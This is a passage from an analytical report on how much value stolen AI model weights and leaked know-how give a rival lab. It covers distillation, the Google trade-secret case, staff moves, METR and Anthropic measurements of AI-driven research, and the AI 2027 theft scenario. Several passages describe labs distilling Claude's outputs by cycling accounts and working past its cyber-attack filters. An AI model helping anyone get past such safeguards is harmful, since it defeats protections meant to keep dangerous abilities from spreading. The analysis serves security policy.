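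The general performance of Chinese models has not weakened since then. When it was released in November, Kimi K3.1 Pro was closer to the best closed models on Raschka's index than Kimi K3 had been in July. But this does not show what would happen if the supply of answers stopped, because American officials say the copying continued.

Kratsios may have a better case if fragility means that copied abilities look stronger on popular tests than they are. In an April evaluation, CAISI (2026), the American government's centre for testing AI models, put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the best models. That is twice the lag on Epoch AI's general index at about the same time. Distillation could produce such a difference if labs copy answers to the kinds of questions in well-known tests, but so could tuning a model to the tests without copying anyone.

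Kimi K3 was much weaker in cybersecurity than its general scores suggest. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested it on 41 recent flaws in the software that runs web programs in the Chrome browser. K3 never achieved the most serious result, an attack that lets the intruder run any code, while the best American models did so for 20 of the flaws on average. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 on average and the best American models reached step 28.5, though K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

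The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain the gap. Anthropic's filters block advanced requests for cyberattacks, so a lab that trained on Claude's answers would have few examples of such attacks. The testers had switched off such filters on the American models. If this is correct, a distiller gets only what the victim lets its customers see, while a thief with the weights also gets the blocked abilities.

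The explanation is plausible for K3, but the limit it describes did not apply to every lab for long. Within months, Zhipu AI, another of the accused companies, released GLM-5.3, which scored almost as high as Anthropic's Mythos Preview on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index. Zhipu either got around the filters or, perhaps more likely, developed much of this ability with its own training tasks. Either way, a lab that starts by copying a model does not seem to have to stay weak in the areas where that model refuses to answer.

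### A stolen model as a teacher

Someone who only wants to run a stolen model needs to distil it only if they lack the chips for the full version. They could then train a smaller model that keeps much of the original's ability, as Apple may do with Gemini under its licence. A company could also train its own model on the stolen model's outputs and sell that, so that the stolen weights never leave its servers.

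Distillation matters most to a thief who wants to build a successor. Even if the thief has to pretrain a new model, the stolen one can write training examples for it, grade its answers and supply probabilities for it to match. This should bring the new model close to the stolen one's level with much less computing than the victim needed. Beyond that level, the thief would depend increasingly on their own reinforcement learning.

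The Chinese cases probably understate what a strong lab could gain from a model's outputs, because the accused companies worked with filtered text and had to keep replacing their accounts. The cases are a poor guide to what a weaker thief could do, because all six companies already trained large models of their own. A group that had never trained one would have trouble using even perfect answers.

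Epoch AI mentions that leading labs could defend against distillation by keeping their most powerful models to themselves or offering them only to a few selected customers. Their rivals would then have to learn from older models. A thief who stole the weights would get around this defence and have a better teacher model than any of its competitors could legally use.

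## Whether the know-how can be taken as well

The argument that a stolen model soon loses its value assumes that the thief cannot also get the lab's know-how. Much of that know-how is in documents that many employees can open, or in the heads of people who may soon work for a competitor. Some of it is easier to take than a weights file, but some is very hard to transfer.

### Twenty specialists on what can leak

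RAND's comparison of weights with insights comes from a larger study of how insights leak, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues published in July 2026. Twenty specialists contributed, ten at a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 and ten separately. RAND also interviewed eight experts for 45 minutes each.

The experts considered 44 ways an insight could leave a lab and five levels of attacker. The levels range from roughly one person with some security skills, a few days and $1,000 to a thousand specialists with several years and up to $1 billion. The experts judged, yes or no, whether each kind of leak was feasible, and the researchers converted the combined answers into scores from 1 to 5. They scored defences in a similar way and used the gap between the two scores to decide where labs needed stronger protection.

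Leaks through people were rated highly feasible at every level, and the workshop participants worried about them most. These leaks often require little skill from the attacker because they depend on mistakes by the lab's staff, such as saying too much in a casual conversation or a conference talk.

A high score means many of the experts thought such a leak could happen, not that it happens often. Most of the twenty worked in security or intelligence, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list only one of them under AI research. The group was well qualified to judge whether a secret can get out of a company, but less qualified to judge whether a competitor could build anything with it.

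The experts agreed that, to prevent these leaks, labs should divide up their knowledge so that few people know all of it. They disagreed about whether the strictest measures were worth slowing research. These measures include on-site living quarters, limits on travel and a ban on remote work with sensitive insights. Few experts doubted that they would improve security or that they would slow research. A lab that rejects them can expect some of its ideas to leak.

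### A formula and a pipeline

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe insights by six properties. Four affect how hard an insight is to protect: its size, the number of people who need access to it, where it is kept, and whether outsiders can detect it by observing the product. The other two, shelf life and transferability (how easily it works in other models or on other hardware), affect how much a thief would want it.

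Their example of a compact insight is attention, the central idea of the transformer, which is the network design behind most current language models. For each token, the network computes three lists of numbers called a query, a key and a value. It compares the token's query with the keys of other tokens, and the closer the match, the more of that token's value it mixes in. In symbols, this is

softmax(QKᵀ/√d) V,

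where Q, K and V contain the queries, keys and values of all the tokens, d is the length of each key, and softmax turns the comparison scores into proportions that add up to 1. An experienced researcher who heard this over the phone could probably write a working version the same day. Google researchers published the idea in 2017, but the workshop participants thought an idea like this could leak through an overheard call or a chat at a party.

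A lab's complete training pipeline is at the other extreme. It may need tens of thousands of lines of code, and it differs from the first example in nearly every property.

| Property | Attention | A complete training pipeline |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Size | One formula and a short explanation | Tens of thousands of lines of code |
| Who has access | Anyone who works on the model's design | Many engineers, most of whom know only their own part |
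| Where it is kept | Memory, notes and code | Code, settings, logs and the team's habits |
| Observability | Hard to see in the answers, easy to see in the weights file | Very little is visible from outside |
| Transferability | Works for text, images and most kinds of chip | Partly tied to the lab's own chips and software |
| Shelf life | Still in use nine years later | Parts go out of date whenever the lab changes its methods |

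Small ideas leak easily, but they can be as valuable as large ones. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong link between an insight's strategic value and how easy it is to protect. The attention mechanism, for example, is a tiny idea but one of the most important in the field.

The pipeline is too large to leak through conversation, but someone with access to the files can copy ten thousand pages almost as easily as ten. They may still not understand the code they copied. The same training recipe often exists as code, as an internal document and in its developers' memory, and each version leaves something out. The code, for example, contains the final settings but usually not the reasons for them.

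### Two thousand pages from Google

The best-documented theft of an AI company's know-how involved files about Google's computing infrastructure. Linwei Ding, who joined Google as a software engineer in 2019, copied more than two thousand pages of confidential documents between about May 2022 and April 2023. According to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, the documents described Google's own AI chips, its systems built from graphics chips, a custom network card, the software that lets the chips communicate, and the software that combines thousands of them into a supercomputer. So the stolen secrets mainly covered how to build and operate the machines, not how to train a model on them.

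While still at Google, Ding founded a company in China called Zhisuan. He told investors that it could replicate Google's AI supercomputers and that he was one of ten people in the world who could do this, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). Prosecutors argued that the documents let him "skip huge parts of the design process". His lawyers replied that he had never used, transferred or tried to sell them, and that more than 160,000 employees and contractors could open many of them.

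In January 2026 a jury found Ding guilty on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. According to MLex's *Former Google AI engineer files reply in support of new trial* (2026), his lawyers later said that the jury had not found 97 of the 112 alleged secrets proven, which would leave 15.

In August the judge, Vince Chhabria, overturned Ding's espionage convictions because prosecutors had not shown that he knew or intended that his actions would benefit the Chinese government. He let the seven convictions for trade-secret theft stand (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). On 1 September he sentenced Ding to a day less than a year in prison and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, 2026). Ding is appealing.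 In October the State Department imposed sanctions on his business network of five Chinese entities (Hess, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*, 2026).

The judge called Ding's theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. He also found that Ding had never used the documents to build a product and seemed incapable of getting his company off the ground, according to a defence filing described in MLex's *Ex-Google engineer seeks home confinement in trade secrets case* (2026).

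Ding had both the documents and several years' experience inside Google, and still built nothing. This fits the view that documents are of little use without a team, but it is weak evidence. Google locked him out of its network in late 2023, only months after he founded his company, and prosecutors charged him in March 2024. That was too little time to build a supercomputer. An established chip company with its own engineers might have learned a lot from the same documents, and a competent thief who passed them to such a company might never have been prosecuted.

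Ding's case suggests that people and documents are worth more together. Ding had worked on Google's systems but still took the files, presumably because he could not remember or work out everything in them. Many of the 160,000 people who could open the same files had no experience building such systems, and the documents alone would not have taught them how.

### When staff change employers

A company can get a lab's know-how by hiring its staff instead of stealing its files. In August 2025 xAI (now SpaceXAI) sued a former engineer who had intended to join OpenAI. A month later it sued OpenAI, alleging that OpenAI had hired xAI staff to get source code and other secrets.

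Judge Rita Lin dismissed xAI's trade secrets suit against OpenAI in February 2026. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026) reports that she wrote that xAI had pointed to eight employees who left for OpenAI around the same time, but not to any misconduct by OpenAI. xAI then revised its complaint and argued that OpenAI had wanted to know about Grok's development and advanced training techniques. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026) reports that Lin dismissed the suit again on 15 June, this time without permission to refile.

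Lin noted that employers routinely ask candidates about their earlier work (Konduparty, 2026). OpenAI said that the engineer, Li, had never worked there and that it neither had nor wanted xAI's secrets. The litigator Sarah Tishler, quoted in Beck Reed Riden's *Sarah Tishler Quoted in Ars Technica Article About xAI v. OpenAI Lawsuit*, explained that xAI had to show that OpenAI received and used the secrets. Proof that a departing employee had downloaded files would not be enough on its own.

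The ruling is about what xAI could show in court, so it does not settle whether any methods moved with the eight employees. It means that a company can legally hire several people from one competitor at once and benefit from their general skill. Separating that skill from the competitor's secrets is hard even for a judge with access to both companies' lawyers.

Teams that leave together are better evidence that people carry ability with them. Three researchers, one from Google DeepMind and two from Meta, founded the French company Mistral in April 2023. The two from Meta had helped build its Llama models. By the end of September, Mistral had released a model with 7 billion weights that, in Mistral's own tests, beat a Llama 2 model almost twice as large. Former OpenAI staff did something similar on a larger scale when they founded Anthropic in 2021. Several had worked on GPT-3, and within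 about two years Anthropic was selling a competitor to ChatGPT.

In neither case can we separate the effect of practical experience from the effect of knowing secrets. Mistral's founders could also use a great deal of published research, including Meta's, and both companies quickly raised money for chips. But other people could read the same papers, and few of them produced a competitive model in five months.

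Microsoft had less success after hiring Mustafa Suleyman and most of the staff of his company Inflection in March 2024. The team had already trained a capable model of its own, but Microsoft's agreement with OpenAI long limited what it could build, and Microsoft still trailed the leaders in 2026. A good team can evidently lose ground after a move if its new employer doesn't let it do the same kind of work.

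### How quickly others built reasoning models

An unpublished method can spread quickly without anyone stealing it, as happened with reasoning models. OpenAI released a preview of o1 on 12 September 2024 but hid most of the model's reasoning from users and did not publish how it had trained the model.

| Developer | First public reasoning model after o1 | Days after the o1 preview |
| --- | --- | --- |
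| DeepSeek | Preview of R1, 20 November 2024 | 69 |
| Alibaba | Preview of QwQ, 28 November 2024 | 77 |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, 19 December 2024 | 98 |
| DeepSeek | Full R1 with weights and method, 20 January 2025 | 130 |

Not all of these early models were as good as o1, but DeepSeek's full R1 came close to it on mathematics and programming. So OpenAI's advantage from keeping its method secret lasted at most about four months after the release.

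Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the concept of reasoning models as an example of an insight that outsiders can easily notice and reverse engineer. OpenAI had also publicly described the main idea of using reinforcement learning to improve the model's reasoning and letting it think for longer. Rivals therefore knew that the approach worked and roughly what it involved, much as the countries that built nuclear weapons after the United States already knew that a bomb was possible. A training trick that leaves no trace in the product could stay secret for much longer.

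DeepSeek had also started before o1 came out. In February 2024 it published the reinforcement learning algorithm it later used for R1. It also had plenty of chips; analysts cited by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues estimate that it had spent well over $500 million on hardware. Its speed is a good indication of what a strong lab can do with a hint, but not of what a thief with little experience could do with a complete recipe.

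Even plentiful chips and published methods do not guarantee quick imitation. Meta had far more chips than DeepSeek and could read the R1 paper, yet it released its Llama 4 models in April 2025 without a reasoning version. That summer it hired researchers from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, some for extraordinary pay. Meta may have had other reasons for the delay, but its managers evidently did not think chips and published methods were enough.

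### Leaked ideas and transferred ability

The value of leaked know-how depends on what the thief wants to do with the stolen weights. If the thief only wants to run the model, one former engineer could supply the missing settings in an afternoon and save weeks of testing. For harder adaptations of the model, a single recruit could explain how the lab organised its training tasks and checking programs but would still have to rebuild many of them.

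For building a successor model, the most useful thing a recruit knows may be which methods failed. A recruit can say in a sentence that a method did not work, and knowing this could spare a competitor some trial runs of the kind that used so much of the computing for Olmo 3. But a recruit knows only part of what the lab tried, just as the British veterans of Los Alamos knew only part of how to build the bomb. Results also depend on the data and software, so a method that failed at one lab may work at another.

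The difference between getting an idea and gaining an ability is easiest to see in the earlier illustration in months. There, a starting lag (G) of six months, a setup delay (d) of one month and a pace (r) of 0.8 gave the thief an advantage until month 26. Suppose the thief also learns an idea that the lab has not yet used in the stolen model, and that the idea is worth k months of the victim's progress. The advantage then lasts until month

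(G + k − rd)/(1 − r).

With k = 1, this is (6 + 1 − 0.8)/0.2, or month 31. If experienced recruits instead raise the thief's pace from 0.8 to 0.9, the advantage lasts until month 51. Leaked ideas would have to be worth five months of progress to make it last as long.

A single leaked idea should therefore reduce a follower's lag once, after which the lag grows at its old rate. If the follower has learned to do the research itself, the lag should grow more slowly or stop growing. A steady supply of leaks can have the same effect, so the lag alone is not conclusive. For a follower progressing at 0.8 times the leader's pace, new leaked ideas worth one month of progress every five months would keep the lag constant. Better chips or more distillation could also do this.

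The clearest evidence that a company had learned to do the research itself would be that it kept its pace after the leaks stopped, instead of starting to fall behind. Such a company would also produce useful methods that the victim did not have, and waste less computing on failed runs than before. Outsiders can sometimes see new methods in published papers, but companies rarely disclose their failed runs, and a company that relies on leaks has a strong reason to hide it.

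In the public record so far, short ideas have spread between strong labs within months, often legally, so a lab whose weights are stolen cannot assume the thief lacks those ideas. People can also take large codebases and documents, as Ding did, but nobody has publicly shown that a recipient used them to match the lab that wrote them. A team's judgment seems to transfer best when several experienced people move together to an employer that gives them enough chips to use it.

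## When the stolen model can do AI research itself

A thief who copies a model's weights gets all of its skills at once, whereas a lab's judgment is hard to copy because it is in people's heads and took them years to acquire. If the model's skills include AI research, the copy could help the thief build its successor. This is the most serious objection to the view that stolen weights are of limited use, which depends on the know-how for improving a model being absent from the file.

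The objection is plausible because of how developers train models. People learn tacit knowledge mainly through practice, and reinforcement learning is a form of practice in which a model can pick up skills that nobody wrote down. If the tasks come from AI research, some of those skills will be ones that AI researchers use.

### What know-how a copy could supply

A stolen model with general research ability is useful to any lab because it can write the code for an experiment, run it, read the logs and suggest what to try next. But a thief can already get some of this help from an open-weight model, so the theft adds only the difference in ability between the two models.

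A stolen model might also have learned its makers' own methods, if they were in its training data. Banerjee mentions online learning, in which a model keeps learning while people use it. A model used inside a lab could absorb the lab's techniques this way. Private material can also get into training data by mistake, as Cursor's code did with Grok 4.5. A thief who asked such a model about its training would probably get fragments of the real methods mixed with plausible inventions, and would have to test them in small experiments. Banerjee also points out that anyone able to steal the weights has probably already stolen many of the lab's secrets, in which case what the model remembers adds little.

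A lab can also pass on its habits to a model without training it on any documents. If the lab trains the model on research tasks from its own software, the model may learn which checks to run first and which settings usually work with that software. A thief who steals the model gets these habits too, though some may not suit the thief's software.

Finally, a copy can help with the engineering needed to run it and train it further. It has to be running before it can help, but a thief could start it inefficiently and have it work on its own serving software. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports figures that OpenAI published in November 2026 on its agents' internal work. The agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference. So a copy could probably watch over a training run fairly well, but the thief would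 still need engineers to make the model run efficiently on unfamiliar chips.

### Skill at tasks with a checkable answer

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures them by the length of the tasks they can complete. It estimates how long each task takes a skilled person, then finds the length at which a model succeeds half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reports that this "time horizon" is doubling about every 3.6 months. The time horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and they usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimisation.

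This suggests that models have many of the practical skills of engineering, such as finding out why a program is slow or why a run has failed. A fast approximate form of division made Cursor's training break down, and a newcomer might have spent weeks looking for the cause. A model that can work through a long list of possible causes might find it in a day. However, at the rate of progress METR measured, a six-month-old model can complete tasks only about a third as long as the newest model can, so a stolen copy's skills soon become outdated.

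METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a small pilot study that comes close to measuring what a researcher gains from a newer model. Participants had eight hours of working time to make a fine-tuning script run faster. METR randomly gave them either Claude Opus 4.6 or Claude Fable 5, which came out about five months later. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that the others reached in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times.

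That is a rough estimate of what a copy of Fable 5 would add on this kind of work for a thief whose own best model is about as good as Opus 4.6. It would add less to research as a whole. If a researcher spent half their time on such tasks and the other half went no faster, they would work only about 1.3 times as fast overall. The study also covers only one task, in which success can be measured with a clock.

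### Judgment, and work inside a real organisation

Models do much worse on tasks where nobody can check the answer quickly. METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning needs a score, and decisions such as choosing a new research direction are hard to score because success is ill-defined or takes a long time to confirm.

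The failure at designing tests matters especially to a thief. The Olmo team had to build its own tests, and a lab that can't tell which small experiments are informative will waste much of its computing power, however fast its agents write code. But Kinniment and colleagues found that models are improving on tasks that are hard to score, so the weakness may be temporary.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that the company has built an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. According to OpenAI, people still set the priorities and judge which ideas to pursue. The company hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

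In November OpenAI reported that its agents complete, without help, 46% of research tasks that last two to four hours, according to Udinmwen. By METR's measure, the best public models succeed about half the time at tasks roughly ten times as long. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from such differences that benchmarks greatly overstate what models can do in practice. He calculates that, for tasks models complete 80% of the time, the length estimated from METR's measure is 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's.

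Both sets of figures could be right, because METR's tasks with checkable answers come with most of what a model needs to know, while work inside a company depends on things the instructions leave out. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, similarly argues in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that even well-organised teams on large projects benefit when everyone has an intuitive grasp of the bigger picture, which the written list of tasks does not fully capture. Dividing a six-month project cleanly enough for people without this grasp to complete it might itself take two months.

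A stolen model would start without that knowledge of the thief's organisation, and the thief would lack the notes and tools the victim's staff had built around the model. But Cotra expects AI agents to document their work far more thoroughly than people do, because they are cheap and patient. That could make it easier to bring a new model into a project. It would also turn some of a lab's tacit knowledge into files, which a thief can copy.

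### What Anthropic has measured

In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development is done by its own model, Claude, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The Chinese technology site IT之家 describes the method in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Anthropic collected about 15,000 model-development tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude then studied how the company carries out each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude rated how automated it was, on a scale from no AI involvement to work that AI does entirely alone.

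By this measure, Claude led about 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Leading means doing most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. Claude at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work, but none of it was fully autonomous.

The model rated its own work, which is a reason for caution. If the method stayed the same, the rise from February is more informative than the exact level. The index also doesn't measure how much faster Anthropic works. If Claude did its 26% of the work instantly and nothing else changed, the work as a whole would go only about 1.35 times as fast.

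METR tried to measure directly how fast Anthropic's models are improving, with unusual access to the company's data and staff. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports its findings. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, or AI developing its own successors. METR estimates that the models have been improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and it attributes most of the acceleration to AI. If the pace doubled and AI caused more than half of the increase, AI alone makes progress between 1.5 and 2 times as fast.

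That is more than Claude could contribute by doing 26% of the work instantly, so much of the benefit probably comes from tasks that people still lead. Someone who stole the model would also need people who could lead those tasks.

Outsiders cannot fully check METR's reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". The company evidently believes that some facts about how it works would help competitors that already have strong models. OpenAI similarly protected its research methods separately from its models in its agreement with Microsoft.

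### If the model makes research five times faster

A simple illustration shows why the fivefold speedup that Banerjee imagines would more likely help a lagging country keep pace than leap ahead.

An ordinary month is the progress a lab makes in a month without a model that can do AI research. In this example, the victim starts using its model in month 0 and makes five ordinary months of progress every month from then on. A rival without the model makes one, so it falls another four ordinary months behind each month.

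Suppose a rival starts six months behind, steals the model in month 0 and has it running a month later. During that month the victim makes five ordinary months of progress and the rival makes one, so the gap grows from six ordinary months to ten. If the rival has as much computing power and skill as the victim, it then progresses at the same rate and the gap stays at ten. If it has less of either, the gap keeps growing.

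The gap here is the difference in what each side's researchers know how to build, even though the thief can run the victim's month-0 model as soon as the copy works. The last column of the table gives this gap in calendar time, which is how long ago the victim was at the thief's current level.

| What happens | Gap after a year, in ordinary months | Gap after a year, in calendar time |
| --- | --- | --- |
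| No theft | 54 | 10.8 months |
| Theft, equal computing power and skill | 10 | 2 months |
| Theft, thief works at four-fifths of the victim's pace | 21 | 4.2 months |
| Theft, thief works at half the victim's pace | 37.5 | 7.5 months |
| Theft, equal resources, but a new model raises the victim's speedup to eightfold from month 6 | 28 | 3.5 months |

With equal resources, the thief's lag in calendar time falls from six months to two. But the thief is further behind in research than when it started, because the victim now makes progress in two months that would ordinarily take ten. Without the theft, the thief would have fallen much further behind. It still does not take the lead, because the victim is using the same model. To overtake the victim, the thief would need more chips or better researchers, or the victim would have to slow down.

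The effect is much smaller with current figures. If AI doubles the victim's pace and the thief's existing models already raise its own pace by half, the gap without a theft grows each month by only half a month of ordinary progress. So for now, a thief would gain little from using the victim's model for research, but the gain would grow quickly if the best internal models became much better than anything the thief could get legally.

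### The theft of Agent-2 in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, April 2025), a fictional forecast based partly on trends in AI progress and about 25 tabletop exercises, describes such a theft in detail. In the scenario, a leading American company, OpenBrain, uses each of its models to speed up work on the next. Its main Chinese rival, DeepCent, is about six months behind.

By early 2026 in the scenario, a model called Agent-1 speeds up OpenBrain's algorithmic progress by 50%, and China could gain nearly as much by stealing it. Chinese leaders expect to get perhaps one chance to steal a model, and they choose to wait for a better one. In February 2027 they steal Agent-2, which triples the pace of OpenBrain's algorithmic progress. Agent-2 is almost as good as the top human experts at designing and carrying out experiments, but at deciding what to study it is only as good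 as a scientist in the bottom quarter of OpenBrain's staff.

In the scenario, DeepCent is using the stolen copy by August and has trained it further. It is two months behind OpenBrain but progressing half as fast, mainly because it has about 10% of the world's AI computing power and OpenBrain has 20%. DeepCent's models make its research 10 times faster, while OpenBrain's newer models make OpenBrain's research 25 times faster. DeepCent also has to train its own models from then on, because OpenBrain has tightened its security. Russia steals algorithmic secrets too, but has no significant AI project in which to use them.

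In the forecast, the theft therefore helps a strong competitor a great deal but does not put it ahead. This does not isolate the value of the weights, because Chinese spies also send home OpenBrain's methods, including the design of the next model. Dean (2025), in *Security Forecast*, a supplement to the scenario, expects such secrets to be much harder to protect than weights. About 1,000 employees at a leading company have broad access to these secrets and could probably reproduce them from memory.

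The scenario's writers later said it was a toss-up whether China would also steal one of the next two models. They decided against it because OpenBrain could quickly make another theft slower and harder, and because a rival only two or three months behind has less to gain from stealing. One commenter on a draft has since come to think a second theft is more likely, partly because models have turned out smaller than the scenario assumed, which makes them easier to steal.

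In July 2025 the writers also added a year and a half to their median forecast for when an AI will be able to do all of a lab's coding. In November 2025 they said that 2027 had been their most likely year for artificial general intelligence and that their medians had always been somewhat later.

Evidence since then puts AI progress ahead of the scenario on one measure and behind it on another. Mowshowitz argues that, given METR's estimate of a doubled pace, the real acceleration is several months ahead of the scenario. Naam finds that the scenario's task lengths are more than 100 times those that OpenAI and Google have measured internally. Apparently, a model can speed up a lab considerably while still failing at long, messy tasks, as long as the lab's staff do those tasks themselves.

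### Chips for experiments

A thief could have enough chips to run thousands of research agents but not enough to run the experiments they propose. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain uses 6% of its computing power to run 250,000 copies of Agent-3, Agent-2's successor, and 25% for experiments.

A thief's shortage of chips matters more when it and the lab both have a model that can do research. Suppose one round of research takes the lab ten days, eight for the staff's work and two for computing. A thief with equal skill but half the chips needs twelve days, so it works at 83% of the lab's pace. Now suppose both get a model that does the staff's work ten times as fast. The lab's round takes 2.8 days and the thief's takes 4.8, so the thief works at 58% of the lab's pace. If the staff's work took no time at all, the thief would work at half the lab's pace, because it has half the chips.

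The thief's research is still two and a half times as fast as before, so the copy is well worth having. But the thief's position relative to the victim comes to depend on chips, and export controls restrict China's supply. The model might reduce this disadvantage by finding smaller experiments that give the same information. Mowshowitz reports that METR saw no bottleneck at Anthropic that would prevent further acceleration, but Anthropic had the analysis of bottlenecks removed from the public version. Anthropic also has far more chips than most thieves would.

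### Records, data and the victim's next model

In *AI 2027*, human researchers at OpenBrain often suggest an idea and immediately learn that AI agents tested it three weeks earlier and found it unpromising. This knowledge comes from a record of past experiments. Unless OpenBrain had trained the model on that record, a stolen copy would lack the knowledge and could spend weeks repeating the same failed experiments. Besides the model, the thief needs either the lab's files or enough computing power to rediscover what they contain.

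The copy also cannot replace all of the lab's private data. It can write artificial training tasks and grade the answers, as several Chinese labs allegedly had Claude do, but it cannot reproduce records of what people did, such as the trillions of tokens from Cursor that went into Grok 4.5. OpenBrain pays people billions of dollars to record themselves doing long tasks. The stolen model was already trained on such recordings, so lacking them matters mainly when the thief trains a new model from scratch.

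The victim, meanwhile, still has the model, the records and the data, and uses them to build a better model. OpenBrain has Agent-3 a month after the theft. Mowshowitz reports that counting Anthropic's recent unreleased models raises the estimated acceleration to about 1.9 times, from about 1.7 in the company's own report on its Haiku model. A lab's best research model may therefore be one the public has never seen. A thief who takes last month's version could start with a research assistant that the victim is about to replace.

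All this assumes that the victim keeps up its pace of research. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for developers to coordinate on slowing the most advanced AI work, and a lab might also stop using a model because it seemed unsafe. In the fivefold illustration, a thief with equal resources stays ten ordinary months behind while both sides use the model. If the victim went back to working without the model while the thief kept using it, the thief would catch up in two and a half months and then pull ahead.
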